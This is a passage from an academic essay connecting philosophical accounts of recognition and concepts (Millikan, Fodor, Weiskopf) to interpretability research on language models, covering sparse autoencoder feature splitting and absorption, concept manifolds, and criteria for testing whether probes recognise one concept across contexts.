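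A more recent proposal replaces the stored impression with a mental file, a collection of information that a thinker takes to be about one thing. Recognising someone would then mean linking a file opened by perception to an older file in memory, so that information could pass between them. According to Abid, the man on the bus is also a counterexample to this proposal. If his files were linked when he recognised the passenger, the man could infer that the passenger cuts meat, but he can't do so until he remembers who the passenger is. Abid suspects that any explanation of recognition in terms of a person's other mental abilities will fail in a similar way, though he doesn't object to explanations in terms of the brain.

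### Millikan's fallible ability

Millikan agrees that thinkers must in some sense know what they are thinking about. She concludes that this knowledge is a skill, the ability to tell when two of one's own thoughts are about the same thing. She argues that it can't be knowledge of a fact, because if I had to know that I was thinking of Alice in order to think of her, I would already have to be thinking of her before I could know it.

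For example, I see a woman walking up the street and take her to be Alice. The next day I hear that the mayor is in Washington. If I know that Alice is the mayor, I conclude that Alice is in Washington. A person can usually recognise the same person or thing in many ways. Millikan says she could identify her daughters by their voices, footsteps, handwriting or nicknames, and she sees no principled way to count the methods. Nobody can recognise a thing in every way it might appear, so knowing what one is thinking of is a matter of degree.

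In *On Clear and Confused Ideas*, Millikan (2000) explains why thinkers need this skill. Her theory is about concepts of what she calls substances: individuals such as one's mother, stuffs such as milk, and natural kinds such as mice. What someone learns about a substance on one occasion tends to hold on others. A person who sees one cat eat fish can expect the next cat to eat fish too. But seeing one red square teaches nothing about other red squares beyond what applies to red things or to square things. The function of a substance concept is to let a thinker reidentify the substance "through diverse media and under diverse conditions", and so collect and use knowledge about it.

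Remembering what a substance is like is useful only because most of its properties are hidden most of the time. But if different properties show up on different occasions, it is hard to recognise the substance again. Suppose someone uses two mental symbols for yogurt, a diamond and a heart. She stores under the diamond that yogurt is good to eat, and under the heart that there is yogurt in the fridge. Unless she grasps that both facts are about the same stuff, they won't help her when she is hungry.

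A thinker can also use the same symbol for something every time and still fail to recognise it. *Ruth Millikan's On Clear and Confused Ideas* (Papineau and Shea, 2002) retells Millikan's example of Zak, a philosophy professor who lost part of his memory after a stroke. Every morning he reads his doctor's name tag and says "Hello, Dr. Helm", but he never remembers having met him. Millikan thinks Zak can't reidentify Dr. Helm, even if his mind produces the same representation each day. But Zak does know to call the man "my doctor", so a little knowledge seems to carry over, unless he works this out afresh each morning. He may therefore still have some ability to reidentify Dr. Helm, though a badly reduced one.

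Reidentification is also bound to go wrong sometimes. Someone who refused to identify a cat until error was impossible would almost never identify one. These errors count as mistakes only if something determines what the concept refers to. Millikan's answer resembles the functional account of the frog that snaps at a bee. As Papineau and Shea explain, the ability to recognise a particular man's face gets its purpose from an older mechanism for learning faces, which natural selection favoured because it kept track of individuals. So if I mistake the man's brother for him, my concept still refers to the man himself.

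*Reidentification and redescription* (Hauser and Fitch, 1998) is a short commentary on Millikan's account of substance concepts, written before the book appeared. Hauser and Fitch object that the account "fails to do away with features", by which they mean attributes of the thing itself, such as fur or a tone of voice, not patterns in a model's activations. They think she has only moved the attributes into an encapsulated module, a part of the mind that works without access to the rest of what a person knows. Researchers who study infants and animals would still have to find out how these creatures reidentify anything.

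Millikan can accept much of this. She says herself that people rely on as many indicators of a substance as they can, including how it looks, sounds and feels. But she denies that these indicators determine what the concept refers to. Someone who recognises cats by their ears and walk has a concept of cats, not of anything with those ears and that walk. Hauser and Fitch's objection doesn't refute that claim, but they are right that an experimenter can't learn how something works just by calling it an ability.

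Papineau and Shea accept the main lines of the theory but raise a different problem. For Millikan, accepting that Cary Grant is Archie Leach (the name he was born with) merges two mental symbols into one rather than adding a belief. But someone who has accepted this for years might glimpse a magazine article and wonder whether Archie Leach was really Clark Gable. If the symbols have merged, she has no separate "Archie Leach" left to wonder about. Millikan replies that people have to reconstruct the separation by guesswork, which Papineau and Shea find implausible for cases like this. One of several repairs they suggest is that the mind treats two symbols as the same for some purposes and keeps them apart for others. A thinker could then have one concept of Cary Grant when choosing a film and two when doubting his biography.

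### Fodor's argument against recognitional concepts

Evans and Millikan both connect having a concept with being able to identify what it is a concept of. Christopher Peacocke goes further for some concepts, such as that of Lincoln Plaza, which he thinks nobody can have without a capacity for recognition. Jerry Fodor denies that any concepts are recognitional in this way. *Observational concepts* (Weiskopf, 2020) quotes his definition, which says that a concept is recognitional if part of what makes it that concept is that anyone who has it must be able to recognise at least some of the things it applies to.

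Fodor's argument depends on how concepts combine. Anyone who has the concept of a pet fish must have whatever it takes to have the concepts of a pet and of a fish. Fodor reasons that if having those two concepts required being able to recognise good examples of pets and of fish, the two abilities should together yield an ability to recognise good examples of pet fish. But someone who knows that a dog is a good example of a pet and a trout is a good example of a fish might still not recognise a goldfish as a good example of a pet fish. Fodor accepts that most people can recognise pet fish, but argues that they can't have got this ability from the other two alone. He concludes that recognition doesn't combine as concepts do, so it cannot be part of what makes a concept the one it is.

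Weiskopf replies to Fodor using the concept of fish food. Suppose that having this concept requires being able to recognise fish and being able to recognise food. The complex concept then inherits everything its parts require, but this doesn't mean that a person who has it must also be able to recognise the coloured flakes in the tub. Fodor finds it arbitrary to let simple concepts be recognitional when the complex ones built from them are not, but Weiskopf thinks we should expect this. A person's visual system may have one analyser for the look of fish and another for the look of food, but that is no reason to expect one for flakes, which don't look much like food. This reply to Fodor's argument seems right, although it shows only that recognitional concepts are possible.

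Weiskopf doesn't believe in recognitional concepts, which a person can have only if they can recognise the things the concepts apply to. His evidence comes from people with associative agnosia, who can often describe what they see but can't tell what it is. One such patient, C.K., could recognise objects by touch that he couldn't recognise by sight, and could answer detailed questions about how they looked. Another, ELM, had trouble identifying things by sight, but he played in a military brass band and could describe the nonvisual properties of brass instruments in detail. Weiskopf infers that these patients kept their concepts even though they could no longer apply them by sight. But C.K. could still recognise objects by touch, so his case shows only that someone can keep a concept without being able to recognise the thing by sight, not that they could keep it after losing every way of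 recognising the thing.

Some patients show roughly the opposite pattern. They lose almost everything they would need to reason about a category, yet remain fairly good at identifying its members. So being able to sort things correctly doesn't guarantee being able to think about them.

Weiskopf's alternative is the observational concept, which perception can make available directly, without going through another concept. The thinker can also use it to plan or reason when no instance is in view. Its connection to perception makes it observational, but it doesn't need that connection to be a concept, so it can survive if the connection breaks. To acquire one, the learner first develops an analyser that groups things by appearance, then connects the analyser's output to a symbol that can be used in thought.

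Observational concepts can only be of things that perception can group together. Jesse Prinz argues that even uncles qualify, because if all the uncles in a room, and nobody else, raise their hands, an onlooker can pick them out by sight. Weiskopf objects that the onlooker doesn't perceive that they are uncles, because the grouping depends on an arrangement that the visual system had no part in, and the uncles look like everybody else once they lower their hands.

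### Concept cells

Some neurons in the human brain respond to one person in very different forms, such as a picture or a written name. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from patients with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. One neuron in one patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, even in costume as Catwoman, to a drawing of her, and to her written name. Neuroscientists now call such neurons concept cells.

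A printed name looks nothing like a face, so the neuron can't have been responding to a shape. But the researchers could show each patient only a limited number of pictures, so they couldn't rule out that the neuron would also respond to someone they hadn't included.

It would still be wrong to say that the neuron recognises Halle Berry. Abid points out that we credit recognition to a whole person or animal, not to parts of its brain. Cells in V2, an early visual area, respond less strongly to familiar things, but V2 recognises them only in a figurative sense. A neuron's response also doesn't settle whether the patient has recognised anyone. Arthur might well have had a neuron that responded to his father's face, voice and name and still have said that the man was an impostor.

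Researchers also need to ask what the rest of the brain does with the response. Papineau and Shea discuss a similar problem with neurons in different areas that fire in step when they represent the same object. The shared timing might be how the brain marks the object as the same, or it might be a side effect. They say the decisive evidence would be that the brain uses the timing as a marker in later processing. For a concept cell, researchers would need to show that its activity helps a patient who learned something from a photograph of Halle Berry to apply it when she next reads the name.

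## When several activation patterns count as one feature

A language model may have one activation pattern for bridges in English text and another for bridges in French text. Researchers use at least three criteria to decide whether such patterns are one feature or two, and the criteria can lead to different answers for the same model.

### Direction, causal job and family

The simplest criterion is direction. Two patterns u and v count as one feature if their cosine similarity,

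cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

is close to 1. But it is unclear how close it has to be. To match features from different SAEs, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, used a cut-off of 0.7 for one language model and 0.4 for another, and chose both after exploring the data. A low cosine can also be due to noise, as with the vectors that Scherbakov and colleagues built from only 8 stories per side.

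Another criterion counts two patterns as doing the same job if later layers respond to them in the same way, so that a researcher could replace one with the other without changing what the model writes. Whether two patterns meet this causal criterion depends on the task. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes Feucht and colleagues' account of how Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, works out which month comes eight months after June. The model converts June to 6, adds 8 using a group of 28 neurons that also does ordinary arithmetic, and converts the resulting 14 to February. June does the same job as the number six in this calculation, but that doesn't show that the model has a single concept of both. Two patterns would have to do the same job across many tasks before we had much reason to treat them as one concept.

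One direction can also have different effects in different places. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, as it wrote a rhyming couplet. At the line break before the second line, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green" at the line break, the last word of the poem changed. Doing the same at any other token had no effect.

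The third criterion is membership in a family, meaning a group of features that work together. The members may point in different directions and perform different parts of a computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway computes an approximate sum, near 92, another computes the last digit, 5, and the model needs both to get 95.

### A probe that adds two features together

The criteria give different results even in an example with two numbers per activation. Suppose texts about bridges have activation (2, 0) in context A and (0, 2) in context B, and all other texts have (0, 0) in both. These are the activations of the English and French texts from the earlier example, shifted so that the negatives are at zero.

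A difference-of-means probe trained on context A has w = (2, 0). Its threshold is 2, the score of the halfway point (1, 0). The probe separates the classes perfectly in context A, where the positives score 4 and the negatives score 0. In context B the positives score 2×0 + 0×2 = 0, the same as the negatives, so the AUROC is 0.5.

A probe trained on an even mixture of both contexts has w = (1, 1) and, as before, an AUROC of 1. It would have the same w and the same scores if the model represented bridges as (1, 1) in both contexts. Training a probe only on A can distinguish these two cases, because that probe would also work on B if the representation were shared. A test of recognition therefore has to hold out a whole context.

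The two patterns could both represent something other than bridges. If every positive text in A happened to mention a river and every positive text in B happened to mention a toll, the pooled probe might just add a river feature to a toll feature.

Real patterns can also overlap partially, and researchers have measured the angles between truth probes to find out how much. Suppose the positives sit at (2, 0.5) in A and (0.5, 2) in B, so their cosine is 2/4.25, or about 0.47. The probe trained on A scores B's positives at 2 and its negatives at 0, so it ranks them perfectly. But its threshold is 2.125, so it classifies every bridge text in B as negative.

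In the original example, the criterion of direction gives two features, because (2, 0) and (0, 2) are perpendicular. Applying the causal criterion requires knowing what the rest of the model does. If a neuron in the next layer adds the two numbers and everything later depends on the sum, both patterns have the same effect and the model has combined them. If separate neurons take the two numbers as input and lead to different outputs, only the probe combines them, though the pooled AUROC is still 1.

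### How SAEs divide features

The problem takes another form with SAEs. Researchers choose the size of an SAE's dictionary, its set of directions, and a single feature in a small dictionary often becomes several in a larger one, which they call feature splitting. Leask and colleagues give an example from earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, in which a feature for base64, a way of writing data as plain text, split into three features, one active on letters, one on digits, and one on encoded text.

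In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for splitting with a simple task, naming the first letter of a word. They used Google's small model Gemma-2-2B and SAEs that Google released for it. One SAE had a feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". To detect such splits, the researchers trained a probe on the single best SAE feature for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever an extra feature raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most of the positives and gives few false alarms.) This kind of split does little harm because the two features together still cover the letter.

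In absorption, a specific feature such as "Lily" activates in place of a general one, leaving gaps in the general feature that are harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found a feature for words starting with "S" that had an F1 of 0.81 but was inactive on "short", even though the model could spell the word and an ordinary linear probe classified it correctly. A feature for the word "short" in its various forms was active instead.

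The researchers then tested whether this feature had taken over the role of representing the first letter. Setting it to zero changed the model's preference for "S" over the other letters far more than setting any other feature to zero did. Next they removed only the part of the feature that lay along the probe's "starts with S" direction. Setting the feature to zero then no longer had a significant effect, so the model had been getting the first letter from that part.

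The "short" feature has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main "S" feature's. But it is about five times as active on "short" as the main feature is on other words, so it adds a similar amount of the "S" direction. The two SAE features are therefore clearly different in direction but the same in their causal role in this task. The most natural explanation is that the model has one direction for "starts with S" and the SAE has spread it over several dictionary entries.

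An experiment on artificial data, where the researchers knew the true features, supports this explanation. They created four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space and trained an SAE on sums of them. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then let the second feature occur only when the first was present. The SAE's entry for the first feature became inactive whenever the second was present, and its entry for the second pointed along the sum of both.

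Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. They tested for it with spelling, which is a narrow task, but their measure is conservative because it counts only cases where the main features are completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates. If an SAE's bridge feature misses some bridges, the model may still represent those bridges in the same way as the others.

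### No standard dictionary

Larger dictionaries might still converge on the right set of features. Leask and colleagues tested this by asking whether SAE features are canonical, by which they mean unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They used eight SAEs for the small model GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma-2-2B.

The first method, stitching, moves features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the smaller SAE then reconstructs the model's activations more accurately, the new feature carries information that was missing. If it reconstructs them less accurately, the feature duplicates something already there. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE half its size. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3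 with it. The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete, since its error on texts with this phrase rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

The second method tests whether features can be broken down. The researchers took the 49,152 directions in one dictionary and trained another SAE, with only 2,304 features, to rebuild them. Each direction was rebuilt as a sum of about four of the new SAE's features. For example, a feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital "E".

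These sums explained only 55% of the variance in the original directions. A language model given descriptions of the parts picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, but the four wrong options were random features, which made the test fairly easy. Grindrod's strips of paper also show that being able to rebuild something from a shared set of pieces doesn't prove that the set contains its real parts.

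The capital "E" is still a reason for caution. A photograph of Einstein contains no such letter, so part of this direction may respond to the written name rather than to the man. If so, two representations of Einstein, such as his name and his photograph, could share most of an activation pattern but not all of it.

Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit their task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, but their results contain no evidence that one size gives the true list of features. The question of how many bridge features a model has may therefore have no answer until someone chooses an SAE. This is a limit of counting with SAEs, and it leaves open how the model itself represents bridges.

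### Concepts on curves

Some concepts are also hard to count because a model represents their values as positions on a single shape. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle. If the days were evenly spaced, Monday and Tuesday would be about 51 degrees apart as seen from the centre, with a cosine of 0.62. Monday and Thursday would be about 154 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.90. Monday and Thursday would therefore be near opposites by the criterion of direction, although both are positions on the same circle.

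*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports more of these shapes, which the researchers call manifolds. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that differed mainly in one respect, such as a temperature, a year or a colour. The activations lay along curves and curved surfaces, with similar values close together. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers also changed gradually.

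The researchers trained five types of SAE on the model. The SAEs mostly used different features for different stretches of a curve, with a lot of overlap and duplication. None of them represented a curve with a small group of features that were all active along its whole length, although an SAE could do so. To represent years, most SAEs had some features that marked the last digit, and so were active once every ten years, and others that marked the decade, but none of these features identified the year by itself.

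To find out which features belong to the same curve, Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. Cosine similarity failed to sort them into the right groups. Two measures of coordinated activity did much better. One was how often a feature is active when another is. The other came from the Ising model in physics, which describes the probability of a pattern of activity s as

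p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i),

where s_i is +1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't. The number h_i accounts for how often a feature is active in general, so the coupling J_ij can isolate the direct link between two features. A positive coupling means that they tend to be active together. A strongly negative one means that they exclude each other, as features for separate stretches of a curve would.

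Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, give a related reason to distrust cosine similarity. They measure how much two features interact in the activation that an SAE rebuilds, and show that this is a product of three numbers,

I = ρ × π × M,

where ρ is the cosine, π is how often the features are active together, and M is the average product of their strengths when they are. A pair with a cosine of 0.8 that is never active together has an interaction of 0. A pair with a cosine of only 0.1 that is active together on a fifth of texts, with an average product of 10, has an interaction of 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.2.

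Coordinated activity isn't enough to make features a family either. In the pooled-probe example, no text activates both numbers, so the Ising model would give them a strongly negative coupling even if one tracked rivers and the other tracked tolls. Bhalla and colleagues themselves consider grouping features afterwards an unreliable workaround.

It is also unclear how far the weekdays form a continuous curve. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines excerpts of ordinary web text that end in a weekday. The researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days, then subtracted the average of the seven versions to remove any shift from the context that they all shared. They concluded that context mainly moves all seven days together and doesn't systematically move one day towards the next. Moving an activation halfway from Wednesday to Thursday may therefore put the model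 in a state that it rarely enters when reading. Engels and colleagues, however, found that the circles reflect a continuous notion of time, so the disagreement isn't settled. The weekday result is also weak evidence about temperatures, which have meaningful values in between.

### Polyphony

In September 2026, Queloz and Beckmann used findings like these to argue that language models are "polyphonic", a term they take from Mikhail Bakhtin, who used it for the many independent voices in Dostoevsky's novels. They argue that a model's output comes from many mechanisms that run in parallel and differ in reliability, with none controlling the rest. They find this plurality in features, in the connections between features, and in whole circuits, the sets of components that carry out a procedure.

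Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found several features related to Texas and grouped them by hand, though accounts of the experiment often mention a single Texas feature. Suppressing the Dallas group in the original model weakened the Texas group but barely affected the features that prompt the model to name a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas group with California features taken from a question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

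The other example is a medical prompt about which other symptom to check for in a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache, pain in the upper right of her abdomen and abnormal liver tests. The model suggested visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Some of the active features respond most strongly to the word "preeclampsia", others to descriptions of its symptoms, and others to any discussion of the condition. Lindsey and colleagues put them in one group. When they suppressed the group, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder.

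Queloz and Beckmann point out that a family of related activation patterns can arise in several ways. The model may hold real duplicates, carry one signal through several layers, or divide a concept into finer ones. Only the last clearly gives the model more than one concept to represent.

Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for a circuit, a small set of connections that could perform a task alone. They repeated the search twenty times, penalising connections they had already used. They found several circuits with little overlap, and no connection was indispensable. In other experiments, suppressing one component led later ones to compensate.

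This complicates the causal criterion. Even if removing a feature changes nothing, the feature may have had a function that another feature took over after the removal. Queloz and Beckmann warn of a similar mistake, which they call the localisation fallacy. A researcher finds a sound circuit for a task, sees that it is inactive in some other cases, and concludes that the model has no sound way of handling them, when the model may be using a different circuit.

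The evidence for the two families is narrower than the general thesis. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes. The features also come from a more interpretable substitute for parts of the model, so splitting and absorption in the substitute could account for some of the plurality. The suppression experiments show that the groups affect the original model's behavior, but not that the model divides its representation of Texas in the same way.

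### From many features to no concept

If a concept brings many manifestations under a single representation, a model with a whole family of features for preeclampsia may seem to have no concept of it. This would be a problem for Queloz and Beckmann's earlier argument, which relies on that kind of unification.

They can reply that a family of features can perform one function. People also rely on many parts for one concept. Millikan can recognise her daughters by their voices, footsteps or handwriting without having a separate concept of each daughter for each method. Neuroscientists use the term degeneracy for the ability of different brain structures to perform the same function. If relying on many parts ruled out having a concept, people might not have many concepts either.

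The preeclampsia case gives this reply some support. The prompt describes the disease without using the word "preeclampsia", but it still activated the features that respond most strongly to that word. Those features then led the model to further symptoms of the disease. This is much closer to recognising one thing in two forms than anything a pooled probe can show.

But this reply is too easy if researchers can group features however they like. Lindsey and colleagues grouped theirs by apparent meaning, so they were already using the idea of a single concept to form each group. They fixed the groups before measuring the effects of suppressing them, so they could not choose the groups that gave the best results. But suppressing a whole group can change the output even if only one member matters, or if the members do unrelated things.

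Choosing the members by causal influence can be less circular. In a separate analysis, Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude's responses to 200 varied harmful requests and ranked features by their influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and they were strongly connected to one another. Their directions fell loosely into several groups. Refusal therefore involves many features if we count by direction, but these features contribute to one outcome.

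To show that a family works as one concept, researchers would also have to activate different members through different manifestations and check that the same consequences follow. The consequences may sometimes differ. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment by Mancoridis and colleagues in which GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft". When asked, it correctly said that the two words don't rhyme. The model may have separate mechanisms for explaining and producing rhyme, or a single one that failed to control the output. If the mechanisms are separate, the model could have a concept of rhyme that it can use when judging poems but not when writing them, much as in Papineau and Shea's example of Cary Grant.

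## What a test of recognition across contexts must include

A probe for bridges can score well without recognising bridges. It may respond to the word "bridge", for example, or to anything about rivers. Each part of a good test rules out one explanation of this sort:

1. **The manifestations share no surface cue**, such as a word or a stock phrase. Otherwise the feature may only detect the cue.
2. **The negatives include near misses.** Otherwise the feature may respond to something broader, such as transport.
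3. **The researcher holds a whole context out of training.** Otherwise the probe may add together a separate feature for each context.
4. **The researcher fixes the threshold in advance.** Otherwise some of the sorting may be due to the researcher, who has adjusted the threshold to suit each context.
5. **An intervention shows that the model uses the feature.** Otherwise it may be a by-product that only the probe reads.
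6. **The model applies information that it received under one manifestation to another.** Otherwise it may respond to both in similar ways without connecting them.

Psychologists have a similar problem with animals, infants and people with brain injuries. The talk abstract *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) proposes using their methods on AI systems, but adds that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. If that is right, no single test is enough. An infant who passes one test for a concept can probably do various related things, but we can't assume the same of a model.

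### Cues and near misses

"Golden Gate Bridge" and "pont du Golden Gate" are in different languages but share two words, so a feature that responds to both may detect only those words. A better test would pair the name with a description such as "the orange crossing north of San Francisco".

Some near misses use the word "bridge" in another sense, such as texts about the card game or a dentist's bridge. Others are about a related topic, like the texts about rivers and ferries that never mention a bridge. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish sensitivity from specificity. A feature is sensitive to bridges if it is active when a bridge is present, and specific to them if it reaches its strongest activations only then.

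Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested for both. Other researchers had looked for "reasoning features" by comparing SAE activations on step-by-step solutions with those on other text. Step-by-step solutions also contain more words like "wait" and "therefore", so Ma and colleagues required a genuine reasoning feature to be active on reasoning, inactive on other text that borrows its phrases, and stable when a paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the logic.

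They also give a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to favour cues. Suppose the activation for a piece of reasoning is

h = a·v₁ + b·g,

where v₁ is the direction of a cue such as "wait" and g is a random vector with k − 1 other dimensions, which stand for the many ways in which pieces of reasoning differ. Even if the SAE has exactly the right directions, its sparsity penalty λ shrinks each coordinate by λ/2, and any coordinate smaller than that becomes zero. With a = b = 1, λ = 0.4 and k − 1 = 100, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The rest of the activation is about as large as the cue in total, but its 100 coordinates have a typical size of only 0.1, so most of them vanish. The theorem that Ma and colleagues prove implies that on average at most about 5% of this part's squared length survives.

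The argument assumes that the cue is the only thing all pieces of reasoning have in common. If they also shared a direction for reasoning itself, an SAE could keep that direction as easily as the cue. So experiments are needed to find out whether SAEs actually miss reasoning in the way the mathematics allows.

Ma and colleagues tested six models in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text, found the words that activated each feature most, and inserted a few of those words into texts without reasoning. Depending on the combination, this increased the activation of 45% to 90% of the features.

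These percentages include small effects. The researchers measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and counted any significant increase of at least 0.2. They tried several ways of inserting the words and classified each feature by the largest effect. In the combination with the lowest total, 45 of the 100 features met the 0.2 threshold, but only 23 showed a large effect of 0.8 or more.

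For 248 of the features that had not responded to the inserted words, the researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write possible counterexamples: texts that contained no reasoning but might activate the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that might not activate it. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it brought the feature above half of its maximum on the original reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted if the feature stayed below 5% of that maximum. After up to ten rounds for each feature, none qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

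This is a harsh test. People misapply their concepts too, and an experimenter with ten attempts could probably find several such mistakes. The result shows that these features can fail to track reasoning, but not how often they do so in ordinary text. It would help to run the same search on features whose meaning nobody disputes and see how many pass. The paraphrases still count against any claim of recognition, because a feature whose activation almost disappears when the same reasoning is put in other words has failed to respond to an instance of that reasoning. Ma and colleagues add that their results concern single SAE features, and that a model could represent reasoning across many features.

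### Holding out a context

The test must include a context that the probe was not trained on. New sentences from the same source don't count, because a pooled probe that adds an English feature to a French one would do just as well on them. Ideally, the held-out context differs from the training context in only one respect. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) trained probes on models that judge answers to maths problems, then applied each probe to a different set of problems. The AUROC fell in all six transfers, by 0.04 to 0.27. But the runs on the two sets also differed in numerical precision and maximum reply length. As the paper acknowledges, the experiment can't show which of these changes caused the drop.

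Even within one context, a probe may learn the task itself instead of relying on what the model has learned. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a probe trained to label parts of speech could memorise that "walk" is a verb and so do well without any information about grammar.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a remedy called a control task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only learn them by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang then define

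selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task has a selectivity of only 5 points, so memorisation could explain most of its success. A probe that scores 93% and 60% on the same tasks is better evidence about the model, despite its slightly lower accuracy. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

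*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks remove the ambiguity of real language, since "love" must always be a noun or always be a verb. The ideal solution is then a lookup table that stores the label for each word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the model had random weights, so this accuracy depends on the model's representations as well as on the probe. Low selectivity might therefore mean only that the model keeps different words easy to tell apart.

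A control task can also target one particular shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) separate successful from failed states taken from a model's written-out reasoning. If states at some positions succeed more often, a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which left each position's success rate unchanged. The real probes' AUROC was higher by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so position alone couldn't explain their success. Someone testing a bridge probe could similarly shuffle the labels among texts on the same topic.

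A test that uses control tasks still needs a held-out context. A probe that adds an English feature to a French one uses real information from the model, so its selectivity could be high. Testing it on a third language would still reveal that it relies on features specific to English and French.

### The threshold

Suppose each activation consists of three numbers. Texts about bridges have the activation (2, 0, 1) in context A and (0, 2, 1) in context B, and all other texts have (0, 0, 0) in both. The first number is nonzero for texts about bridges only in A, the second only in B, and the third in both.

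A difference-of-means probe trained on A has w = (2, 0, 1). The halfway point is (1, 0, 0.5), so the threshold is 2×1 + 1×0.5 = 2.5. The positives in A score 2×2 + 1×1 = 5, well above the threshold. In B the results are:

| Texts in context B | Score | Probe's answer at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| About bridges | 2×0 + 0×2 + 1×1 = 1 | not a bridge |
| Other texts | 0 | not a bridge |

Every positive scores higher than every negative, so the AUROC is 1. But the probe classifies every text as negative, so its accuracy on a balanced set is 50%, the same as guessing.

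The accuracy is the relevant measure of recognition. Recognising a bridge in a new setting means identifying it as a bridge without first being shown which things in that setting are bridges. The AUROC compares B's positives with B's negatives, so it shows that w carries some information about bridges in B. Using that information to classify texts would require a new threshold between 0 and 1, and if the researcher chooses it with labelled examples from B, B is no longer a held-out context.

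The perfect AUROC also requires scores without noise. If the scores varied around these averages with a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC would stay close to 1 in A, where the classes are 5 points apart, but fall to about 0.76 in B, where they are 1 point apart.

Low accuracy can have a less serious cause. If the positives and negatives in B had all scored three points lower, the context would have shifted all the activations without weakening the response to bridges. The researcher could correct for this by averaging the scores of some ordinary texts in each context and subtracting that average from the context's other scores, as long as they fixed the rule beforehand. This correction wouldn't help in the example, because the negatives score 0 in both contexts and only the positives' scores have changed.

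*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes on medical questions in several styles and found that the best threshold varied widely. For Llama-3-8B, on a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.64 for textbook wording, 0.97 for a patient's wording, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial wording. The ranking was much more stable. On Gemma-2-2B, a probe trained on textbook wording had an AUROC of 0.73 on that style, 0.75 on patients' wording and 0.67 on clinical notes. AUROCs this modest mean that the two classes overlap a lot, so some of the variation in the best threshold may be due to chance. Still, a threshold chosen for textbook questions would be almost useless on colloquial ones if the best threshold for those really is 0.04.

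### What transfer can prove

The probe trained on A fails in B, even though the two contexts share a feature. A probe with w = (0, 0, 1) and a threshold of 0.5 would classify every text in both contexts correctly. Training on A produced a different probe because it gave more weight to the first number, which separates A's texts even better than the third does.

Training on more contexts can bring the shared feature out. Suppose there are n training contexts. In each, the positives have a value of 2 on a number peculiar to that context and 1 on the shared number. With equal amounts of text from each context, a difference of means gives each of the peculiar numbers a weight of 2/n and the shared number a weight of 1. The threshold is

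2/n + 1/2.

In a new context, the positive examples score 1, because only the shared number has any weight there. A probe trained on one context has a threshold of 2.5 and misses all of them, while a probe trained on five has a threshold of 0.9 and detects them all. Without the shared number, they would score 0 no matter how many contexts the researcher had trained on.

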